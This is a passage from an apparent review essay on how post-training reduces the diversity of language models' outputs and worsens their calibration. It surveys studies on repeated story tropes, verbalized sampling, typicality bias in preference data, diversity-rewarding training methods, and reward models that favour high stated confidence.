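The paper concludes that tuning overshot, leaving the model further from people than the base model was. Its figures support the overshoot but not the greater distance. The base model had 27 percentage points too much conflict, and the final model has 12.5 points too little. For surprise, the gap shrank from 12 points to 8, and for neutral sentences it stayed at 16. By these figures, the tuned model's calm prose is at least as close to the magazine's as the base model's melodrama was.

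The tuned model also adapted little to its source. The combined share of conflict and surprise differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least charged collections in human endings, but by only 3.3 in the final model's continuations. This looks like a loss of across-input diversity, for which the summarisation experiments gave only tentative evidence. But the comparison is between people and the final model, so some of the loss may already have been present in the base model.

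The researchers didn't test whether readers notice any of these changes. They make no claim about the quality of the stories.

#### Lighthouses

Researchers can also connect repetition with tuning by looking for its source in the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five prompts to sample 20,000 stories from four current models. Eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between models. They included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, lighthouses, and professions such as clockmaker and librarian.

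These words are rare in published fiction and in pretraining data, but Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data that all current models have probably used. Even there, other kinds of stories, including many with copyrighted characters or adult content, outnumber lighthouse stories. So the models don't simply copy the average story in their post-training data. A small set of examples seems to have had an outsized effect, as one would expect if rewards amplify a slight preference. However, this evidence shows only that the outputs match some of the data. Removing those examples and training again would test the effect directly.

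### Patterns that surface measures miss

A story about a widowed fisherman who repairs a boat and one about a teenager who loses a chess final might share few words, and an embedding network would place them far apart because their topics differ. Yet both might open with the weather, turn to disappointment and end in quiet acceptance, and someone who had read fifty such stories would know how the next one ends.

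A 2026 workshop paper, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, measures how much stories vary in their emotional arcs and the way they open. Both became less varied during post-training, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this type, which favours training stories that differ from others written for the same prompt.

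Whether a method of this kind preserves variety in emotional arcs depends on how it measures difference. If it counts words or compares embeddings, a model can satisfy it by changing the setting and characters while keeping the arc that the reward favours. The diversity term then does not discourage the repeated arc, and the reward keeps strengthening it. The workshop paper similarly suggests, as a preliminary diagnosis, that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward.

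Tuned models also develop their plots more evenly than people do. Li and colleagues measured how far each sentence moves from the previous one in embedding space, then divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their mean. Human *New Yorker* endings scored 0.105, the base model 0.096, the SFT model 0.089 and the DPO and RLVR models 0.081. The tuned models' jumps were as large as people's on average, but varied less in size. Comparing whole stories with each other can't detect this difference, because the pattern is within each story.

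### The best story out of many

None of these studies tests whether tuning makes a model's best story less original. Variety and peak quality can move in opposite directions. Suppose judges rate originality out of 10, and a base model's stories average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, while a tuned model's average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. If each model wrote five stories, the base model's best would average about 7.3 and the tuned model's about 7.2. With twenty stories each, the averages would be about 8.7 and 7.9. But if tuning raised the average to 8, the tuned model's best of twenty would be better on average than the base model's, despite its narrower range.

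Someone has to judge the stories to find out which case applies. In the poetry contest described earlier, the base model won all four prizes for originality, but there were only five short poems per model on each topic, so the evidence for a loss of originality in the best work is limited. The utility score in NoveltyBench doesn't add to this evidence, because it sums the value of a sequence of answers rather than measuring how good the best one is.

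### Simulated people with their own concepts

A group's answers can vary even when its members don't differ in their views, because each person may be torn between the same two views. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to separate differences between people from uncertainty within each person. They tested ten models with 7 billion parameters each and compared the results with earlier data from human participants.

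In the colour task, 150 simulated people named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "tomato" and "optimism", and answered twice for each word. Some prompts described a person by race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Others began with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, either intact or with its words scrambled. For each word, the score is the average absolute difference between how far apart one person's two colours are and how far apart different people's colours are. Human participants scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower than their untuned counterparts, a much smaller difference than the one between models and people.

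As printed, the formula doesn't separate differences between individuals from variation in each individual's answers. If red and blue are 100 units apart, a group scores about 35 whether half its members always answer red and the other half always blue, or everyone tosses a coin between the two each time. This happens because the formula takes the absolute difference person by person before averaging. A low score still means that the answers varied little, but a higher one doesn't necessarily mean that individuals differ.

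The second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, using ten animals and ten US politicians. A statistical model grouped the 1,800 simulated people by their patterns of answers and estimated the probability that they held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For human participants, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. It was much lower for most models, and preference tuning reduced it by a further 0.08 on average. Unlike the human participants, the models did not show a higher probability for politicians than for animals.

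Their answers did vary, however. Two simulated people agreed with each other about as often as two real people did, or less often. But the variation lacked the consistency that would indicate groups with different concepts. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt increased the diversity scores more than describing a person did.

The study provides little evidence about the difference between base models and assistants, because Murthy and colleagues dropped its only true base model, Llama 2, from both tasks after it gave too many invalid answers. The remaining pairs compare an instruction-tuned model with a preference-tuned one, and some share only a base model, so their SFT data differ as well. In all the remaining pairs, the preferences came from AI rather than people.

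### Essays by people with a model's help

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied the views people express when a model helps them write. They hired 38 writers to produce 300 essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer produced three essays: one alone, one with the base model davinci and one with text-davinci-003. Some writers did several sessions. When writing with a model, they could request five suggested continuations at any point and accept or ignore them.

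A language model summarised each essay as a list of key points. The researchers then measured how much the lists for one topic overlapped and what share of all the points were distinct:

| Measure | Alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text written by the model | – | 36% | 32% |
| Average overlap with other essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 94% | 93% | 88% |

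Scores with text-davinci-003 differed statistically significantly from those with davinci and those for writing alone. Scores with davinci were slightly worse than those for writing alone on both measures, so a small effect remains possible even though these differences were not statistically significant.

The platform recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could trace the loss of diversity to the text that text-davinci-003 supplied. Its five suggestions overlapped with each other almost twice as much as davinci's did (0.20 against 0.11), while the writers' own phrases and arguments were about as varied with either model. The effect on the essays was modest partly because people still wrote two-thirds of the text.

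Comparing the base model davinci with the tuned model text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model and the comparison covers all its post-training. The loss of variety also applies to the essays as a set. Each writer's essay may have been as good and as personal as before, even though readers of all hundred found fewer different arguments.

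### Views that a model can no longer express on request

A model may favour one view by default and still argue for another when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model towards one view also weakens its ability to take the opposite one. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of six pairs of values, for twelve runs per model. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

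Within a small fraction of the first pass through the SFT data, the models were choosing the favoured side on nearly all new questions. Dierking and colleagues call this *default collapse*. It also appeared on questions about work and family, topics absent from the training data.

The models also gradually stopped following instructions to answer from the opposite side, which the researchers call a loss of *steerability*. This happened with all three training methods, and faster when the KL penalty was weaker. The formula for the optimum predicts default collapse but not the loss of steerability, because it applies to each prompt separately and no training prompt specified a particular view. That effect must come from how the network generalises from its training prompts.

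To find out whether the models couldn't or wouldn't comply, the researchers asked them which of the two actions expressed a given value. When steering failed, the models usually got this question wrong too. Less often, they understood the instruction but refused to follow it. In the final Llama models, the ability to identify the right action and the ability to follow steering were both close to zero.

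I doubt that the models had lost the knowledge itself. A question counts as recognised only if the model picks the right action for both values, so a model that picks its trained action whatever the question scores zero. When the models answered in their own words, some could still argue for the opposite side after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions, though this ability also declined with more training. And a small amount of further training on recognition questions brought both abilities back above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. (The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, which may have helped.)

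This is the most controlled evidence on the range of views, since the only difference between two checkpoints is the training in between. But GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant when the experiment began, and the training was deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary preference data mix many values and disagreements. The evidence on how views change over the whole path from base model to assistant is mostly indirect. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's finished Think model had 78% less semantic diversity on contested topics than its base model, but embedding distance can fall either because a model has dropped a minority view or because it puts every view into each answer.

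## Whether prompts or retraining bring the variety back

In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, models that would no longer argue for one side when asked regained the ability after a little more training. Which remedy works is evidence of what tuning did. If rewording the request is enough to get varied answers, the model can still produce them, and tuning changed only its default. Tuning probably did more than that if every rewording fails and only retraining or the base model supplies the variety.

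A prompt that brings back varied answers shows that the model kept those answers through fine-tuning. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence that the answers are gone, because the prompt may just be bad. Retraining that restores variety doesn't show whether the model had kept the answers, because it may either uncover old ones or teach new ones.

Bringing variety back can mean making the tuned model's answers more varied or restoring the base model's distribution. Suppose a base model names California five times as often as Wyoming when asked for a US state. If a remedy makes the tuned model name all fifty states equally often, its answers are varied but don't match the base model's distribution.

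### Asking for five answers instead of one

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy that needs no training. Their prompt asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. They reason that a heavily tuned model gives the most likely reply to any request. A request for one joke therefore gets a stock joke, but the most likely reply to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a whole distribution, which could resemble the one the base model learned.

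They compared this prompt with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. Ten models wrote 30 answers to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much semantic diversity as asking for one answer at a time. The first two rows below average the joke results over the ten models, and the last row comes from 40 factual questions with at least 20 valid answers each:

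| Measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes, embedding distance (%) | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, quality out of 100 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Jokes, human-rated difference (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Stories, human-rated difference (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Poems, human-rated difference (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Valid answers found in 100 tries | 10% | 64% | 67% |

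For jokes and factual questions, most of the gain comes from the plain list, and the probabilities add little. They seem to add more for stories and poems, but the ratings for those cover only ten topics and one model per task.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently tested Verbalized Sampling and found that it did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers generated, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers with GPT-4o, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Much of that gap came from putting the request in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) instead of the user's message. When both requests were in the system prompt, the plain one covered 76.3% and the one that also asked for probabilities covered 77.6%.

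A list helps because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, as tuned models did in the lists of random integers that West and Potts collected. Avoiding repeats may also explain some of the die-rolling results in *Verbalized Sampling*, where models rolled a six-sided die in lists of five. The KL divergence from an even distribution fell from 0.93 for single rolls to 0.06 for plain lists and 0.03 for lists with probabilities. A model that never repeats a face within a list will get nearly even totals, even though real rolls often repeat.

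Lists are therefore good evidence that a tuned model can still produce many different answers, and they help someone who wants five ideas. But they don't add variety when a million people each ask for one idea, unless software requests a list each time and picks an answer from it at random.

The extra variety reduced quality only slightly on average, although Llama 3.1 70B's joke score fell from 84.3 to 76.4. Accuracy on 300 factual questions was 33%, against 31% for direct prompting, and the models refused 97.5% of harmful requests instead of 98.2%. The variety also made the output somewhat more useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues used each prompt to generate 1,000 math problems, then trained small models on them. Without this training, the small models' average accuracy on three math tests was 32.8%. It rose to 36.1% with problems from Verbalized Sampling and 34.3% with problems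 from plain lists, but fell to 30.6% with problems requested one at a time.

### How close the answers come to the base model's

In one of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models write poems after each training stage. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout.

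So on this task, DPO halved the variety of the poems the model wrote by default but hardly changed how varied they could be under the other prompt. Variety had already dropped from the base model's 45.4% to about 30% after SFT, and the prompt didn't reverse that drop. Prompts for variety also fell short of the base model in the story tests by Springer and colleagues. Some of the lost variety may have been low-quality poems, because the base model's score has no quality threshold.

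A high diversity score doesn't show that the base model's proportions have returned. To test whether they had, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to list all the US states with a probability for each. They compared the average probabilities with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public web corpus that stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. The KL divergence was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude. A plain list, which gives every state equal weight, scored 0.44, so the probabilities do add information here.

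Jang and colleagues found that tuned models can fail to sample from a distribution that they state correctly. Verbalized Sampling avoids this problem if a program makes the random draw from the stated probabilities. The Verbalized Sampling paper also proves that such a prompt can reproduce the base model's distribution, but the proof assumes that the stated probabilities are equal or close to the base model's, so it doesn't show that a tuned model will state those probabilities.

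In simulated conversations about donating to a charity, Verbalized Sampling made the overall distribution of donations more realistic but individual donations only slightly more accurate. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations averaged 0.39 with direct prompting and 0.20 with Verbalized Sampling. A small Llama model trained on real conversations reached 0.12. The average error for each simulated person fell only from 0.65 with direct prompting to 0.63 with Verbalized Sampling.

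### A taste for typical text

Zhang and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the preference data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may favour a typical answer over an equally good unusual one. The researchers call this *typicality bias* and write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α log p₀(y)

where u(y) is how good the answer really is, p₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum, with the base model as the reference, gives

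p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

For answers of equal merit, the last factor cancels. Tuning then raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever the bias is positive.

Suppose three equally good answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing them by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This is like sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5, and it happens even if no annotator dislikes the rarer answers.

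To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Annotators usually gave the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

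These estimates can't go straight into the formula, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.05, as in the experiments by Kirk and colleagues, that gives a power of 1.1 and changes the three probabilities only to 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. Using 0.57 directly would give a power of 12.4 and raise the first answer's probability to 99.8%. The bias could therefore have a small effect or an overwhelming one, depending on how the estimate carries over to the total, which the paper doesn't resolve.

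The test may also pick up other preferences, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear text may be more predictable. The regression doesn't control for length either, which is a possible confound because models usually become more certain as a text goes on, raising the average for long answers. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. That comparison didn't control for correctness, and in one of the datasets the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

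Typicality bias also can't explain every case of narrowing. Raising probabilities to a power keeps them in the same order, so the base model's most likely answer should stay the most likely. But tuning changed the most likely answer in one of Ansari's random-number tests, and the lighthouse keepers in the stories that Hamilton and Mimno sampled are not typical of pretraining data. Most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3's Think model also came before preference tuning began. The bias is probably real, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test its effect directly by training on preference data with the bias removed.

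### Preference tuning that adds variety

If biased preferences can narrow a model, preferences for unusual answers should be able to widen it. Samuel and colleagues tested this with a method called ReDiPO, which applies ordinary DPO to a finished assistant but changes how the pairs are made:

1. The base model and the assistant each write 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, keeping the subject.
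3. A safety filter and a reward model remove unsafe and poor answers.
4. Each remaining answer gets a diversity score, which is one minus its embedding similarity to the closest other answer.
5. Among pairs with similar rewards, the answer with the higher diversity score becomes the preferred one. Only the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in diversity go into training.

An earlier method, DivPO, pairs a diverse answer from the high-reward group with a less diverse one from the low-reward group, so its pairs differ in quality as well as variety. The researchers compared the methods on NoveltyBench, counting the different answers in ten samples:

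| Version | Qwen3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.78 | 8.17 | 8.79 |
| Assistant | 2.56 | 5.57 | 5.16 |
| Assistant told to be original | 3.75 | 6.34 | 5.21 |
| After ordinary DPO | 2.56 | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| After DivPO | 2.57 | 5.23 | 4.97 |
| After ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.43 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO raised the count by 134%, 33% and 44%, while DivPO changed it by 0%, −6% and −4%. The Llama results show most clearly that the preferences matter more than the algorithm. DPO applied to the same assistant lowered the count to 3.67 when the pairs favoured higher rewards and raised it to 7.42 when they favoured unusual answers of similar quality. The formula for the optimum allows both outcomes, depending on which answers the reward favours.

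The labels also mattered more than exposure to the base model's ideas. Choosing pairs at random on Olmo 3 gave a count of only 5.76, and leaving out the rewriting step gave 6.64.

The models mostly kept their other abilities. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell slightly on all three models, and scores on difficult user prompts changed by less than a percentage point. The main exception was Llama's accuracy on IFEval, the test of precise instructions, which fell from 74% to 68%.

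Samuel and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't produce these gains, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They tried three system prompts that asked for original or uncommon answers. They didn't try asking for a list of answers, which worked far better than asking for a single answer in the other studies.

No retraining run took more than about five GPU-hours, which suggests that much of the variety was still in the models. The test prompts came from a different source than the training prompts, so the models couldn't repeat answers they had just learned. It seems more likely that the retraining made them more readily produce ideas they had learned earlier.

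ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the gap to the base models in the number of different answers, but that count doesn't show whether the base models' own answers came back. For example, when prompted for a monster for a game set underground, the Qwen assistant kept inventing ghostly children with names such as Glimmermaw and Hollow Glimmer. After ReDiPO, all ten monsters counted as different, but seven still had "Glimmer" or "Gloom" in their names, compared with none of the base model's ten.

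### Rewards for difference and plans from pretraining

Reinforcement learning can reward variety during training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, a method that samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a classifier to group those with the same meaning. It multiplies each answer's quality reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If six answers tell the same joke and the other two each tell a unique joke, DARLING multiplies the rewards for the six by 2/7 and the rewards for the two by 1. At equal quality, a unique joke therefore gets 3.5 times the reward of a repeated one.

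On NoveltyBench, the Llama 3.1 8B assistant started at 5.28 different answers out of ten. Reinforcement learning for quality alone cut this to 2.08, while DARLING raised it slightly to 5.49 and also improved quality scores. So for this model, DARLING mostly prevented a further loss of variety. The larger Llama 3.3 70B gained more, from 2.95 to 4.26. These scores may overstate the method's benefit, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier.

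DARLING shrinks an answer's bonus as the answer becomes common, so among equally good answers the reward pushes towards equal shares, whatever shares the base model gave them. It also rewards only differences that its classifier recognises, and earlier work found that emotional arcs and story openings can become uniform even under training meant to protect diversity.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes the variety depend on the prompt. It trains Qwen3-8B to answer under six numbered roles, with prompts such as "You are role 3", and rewards answers that differ from those of the other roles and pass a quality threshold. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different ones, up from about 18 before training. Without a role in the prompt, it is meant to behave like an ordinary assistant, so someone who tested it only that way could miss this variety.

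The method from Springer and colleagues comes closest to preserving the base model's distribution. During base training, they put a short annotation before each document that lists features such as its topic and the people in it. The model learns to write this annotation first, as a plan, and then a text that follows it. SFT examples also contain annotations, but they leave the annotation tokens out of the loss, so SFT trains the model to answer from a given plan without training it on which plans to choose.

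Suppose the base model plans sea stories 40% of the time, crime stories 30% and family stories 30%, while 80% of the stories in the SFT data are about families. Ordinary SFT would move the model towards 80% family stories. The annotated version should stay close to the base model's mix and still learn to write each kind well.

In the story test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in semantic diversity between ordinary SFT and the base model. The match with the base model is unlikely to be exact, because the same weights produce both the plans and the answers, so training on the answers can still shift the plans. The method also requires annotations from base training onwards, so a developer can't simply add it to a finished assistant. The experiments cover only SFT, and a later round of preference tuning could still favour the plans that lead to the best-liked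 stories, unless it also avoided training the choice of plan.

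## Confidence before and after tuning

Tuning can make a model overconfident as well as less varied. The evidence differs between the probability of an answer token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and a confidence that the model states in words, such as "90% sure". (Some oversight tools rely on the third measure, agreement between repeated samples.)

Overconfidence is easy to correct when a model's higher confidence still goes with higher accuracy. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time when its confidence is 99%, and 71% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Anyone who has measured these gaps can lower the confidence figures to match the accuracy. But if the model puts 99% on every answer, no correction can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

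ECE mixes these two faults. The usual measure of the second is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. In the earlier example, a model got seven of ten answers right at 90% confidence and six of ten right at 60%. Its ECE was only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance.

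### Repairing a model with one temperature

The idea that base models are well calibrated and tuned ones aren't comes largely from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They gave Anthropic's base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, a wide range of multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the models assigned to each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and a few worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further.

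As a quick side experiment, they tested an RLHF model made from the same base models. Its probabilities were far too extreme, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations. On a question with two options, a model that gives one of them 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 raises the odds to the power 1/2.5, which makes them about 6.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. The same setting turns 0.90 into 0.71 and leaves 0.50 unchanged, and it never changes which option the model prefers.

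A single temperature can correct calibration if tuning has raised all the base model's probabilities to roughly the same power, as the formula for typicality bias predicts. It fails if the reward favours some answers regardless of their probability under the base model. Suppose a base model gives the right date a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, and the reward multiplies the odds of the wrong date by 7.4, as in the first worked example of tuning. The wrong date's probability rises to 0.76. A temperature of 2.5 lowers it to 0.61, so the model is less overconfident but still favours the wrong date. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't undo.

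The best-known before-and-after comparison is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. The second figure is small partly because it averages the error over all four options of each question. If a model puts 95% on its chosen option and is right 85% of the time, its confidence in that option is 0.10 too high. Its confidence in the other three is 0.10 too low in total, so the average error over the four is only 0.05. An ECE of 0.074 could therefore mean that the model's confidence in its chosen answers was nearly 15 points too high. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, and ECE alone doesn't show how much of the error temperature scaling would have corrected.

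### Which stage does the damage

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained the base model LLaMA 7B with SFT and then RLHF. At each stage, they measured token probabilities on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

Zhu and colleagues compared two sets of examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), cut to the same size. One came from Alpaca, which a GPT model generated, and the other from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Calibration generally worsened with each of three passes through the data, and it worsened more with Alpaca. The researchers suspect this is because Alpaca's examples are more alike.

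RLHF then added no significant calibration error over three more passes. This is only weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, though it is often taken as a defence of it. To save computing power, the researchers ran the RLHF stage with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their SFT tests had shown that LoRA protects calibration, with error rising only slightly from pass to pass. So either RLHF is harmless once a model has been through SFT, or LoRA prevented the harm. The preferences also came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

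*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted high-confidence errors across the Tülu 3 checkpoints, which are built on Llama 3.1 8B. The rate of these errors was 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR. The final rate is 13.7 times the base model's, which implies that the base model's rate was about 0.3% and that most of the rise came before RLVR. The count doesn't measure calibration, because a model that becomes more confident overall can make more high-confidence errors even if it makes fewer errors in total.

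SFT can also repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already finished assistant, with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on identical data. SFT produced an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by making the model more accurate, and DPO had much the same effect. SFT could learn the relevant frequencies because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, including questions about whether an answer was right. Alpaca contains no comparable data for MMLU. Skobelev and colleagues found the same pattern for variety.

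*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared twelve ways of scoring confidence on six models and three datasets, and found that calibration could change considerably after one SFT pass through the data. The best scoring method also depended on the number of passes.

#### Weights and chat template

Most comparisons change the weights and the prompt format together. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated them with the same three conditions that Peeperkorn and colleagues used for stories. These are the ECEs on MMLU, again counted over all four options:

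| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the tuned weights added 13.1 points of error and the template added another 2.7, so the template matters much less here than it did for variety. The increase from the weights varied widely between models. Gemma 3 4B alone accounts for two-fifths of the total, and in each family the larger model's increase was less than half of the smaller one's.

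Unlike some of the loss of variety, the loss of calibration is not a side effect of removing bad answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026), a separate study of three model pairs, found that the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B were equally accurate on MMLU, at 72%. But the tuned version spread its probability over far fewer options, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21, compared with 0.04 for the base version.

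### Reward models that favour confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, propose that a cause of overconfidence lies in the preference stage itself. They had models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, two SFT models used a broad range of confidence scores, while the versions trained further with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top.

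To find out why, they tested the reward models on pairs of answers from RewardBench, in which one answer of each pair is known to be better. They added a line to each answer with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with the high score above the other, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better one the low score, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than without the scores.

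RLHF would amplify a reward model's bias toward high confidence scores, since a language model can get the extra reward by always writing "9". The source of this bias is less clear. Preference data rarely contain confidence scores, so the reward models may have learned that people like assured answers, or they may simply treat a high number as a good grade.

The paper's training results only partly fit the explanation. It reports that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. For Mistral 7B, ECE did rise on five of six datasets when the model answered directly, though by less than two points each time. For Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons. Accuracy explains much of this. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On grade-school math with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its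 ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Its average stated confidence must have risen slightly, from about 98% before PPO to over 99% after, so the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy.

In a better test of the reward-model explanation, Leng and colleagues asked for a confidence score in some of the PPO training prompts, so that the reward model's bias toward high scores could directly shape the scores Llama gave. Llama's ECE was higher than after ordinary PPO in nine of twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, it was 0.22 instead of 0.17, and AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.51. They then kept these prompts but retrained the reward model to favor high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. With direct answers, Llama's ECE fell on all six datasets, to 0.12 on CommonsenseQA. Since only the reward model had changed, this is good evidence that its bias toward high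 scores harms calibration. AUROC recovered only to 0.56, so the new scores were mainly lower rather than better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF did little to token probabilities under a method that protects them. Leng and colleagues found that reward models push up stated confidence. Because these are different measures of confidence, the two findings could both be true of the same model.

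### Asking a model how sure it is

If tuning spoils token probabilities, one could ask the model for its confidence instead. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried this on five assistants and found that stated confidence was often better calibrated. Their best prompts asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and took the likeliest guess as the answer. These are the ECEs on SciQ, a set of science exam questions:

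| Model | Model's own probability (estimated) | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking for one guess and a probability improved calibration slightly for three models and worsened it for the two Claude models. Most of the gain came from having the model consider alternatives. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, however, asking for one guess alone cut ChatGPT's calibration error from 0.140 to 0.068.

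The first column of the table gives the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Tian and colleagues used this estimate because most of these companies didn't release token probabilities, although the table is often cited as a comparison with them. If all ten answers agree, the estimate is exactly 1, and no temperature can lower it. Tian and colleagues also examined the actual token probabilities of Llama 2 70B and found that RLHF generally made both the scale and the ranking of those probabilities worse.

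Stated confidence improved the scale of the confidence scores much more than their ranking. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by a model's accuracy when they kept only its most confident answers, with 1 as the best possible score. On SciQ, ChatGPT scored 0.752 with the estimated probabilities and 0.763 with four stated guesses, while GPT-4 scored 0.820 and 0.815. Claude 2 and Llama 2 did clearly worse with four stated guesses.

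#### Newer models

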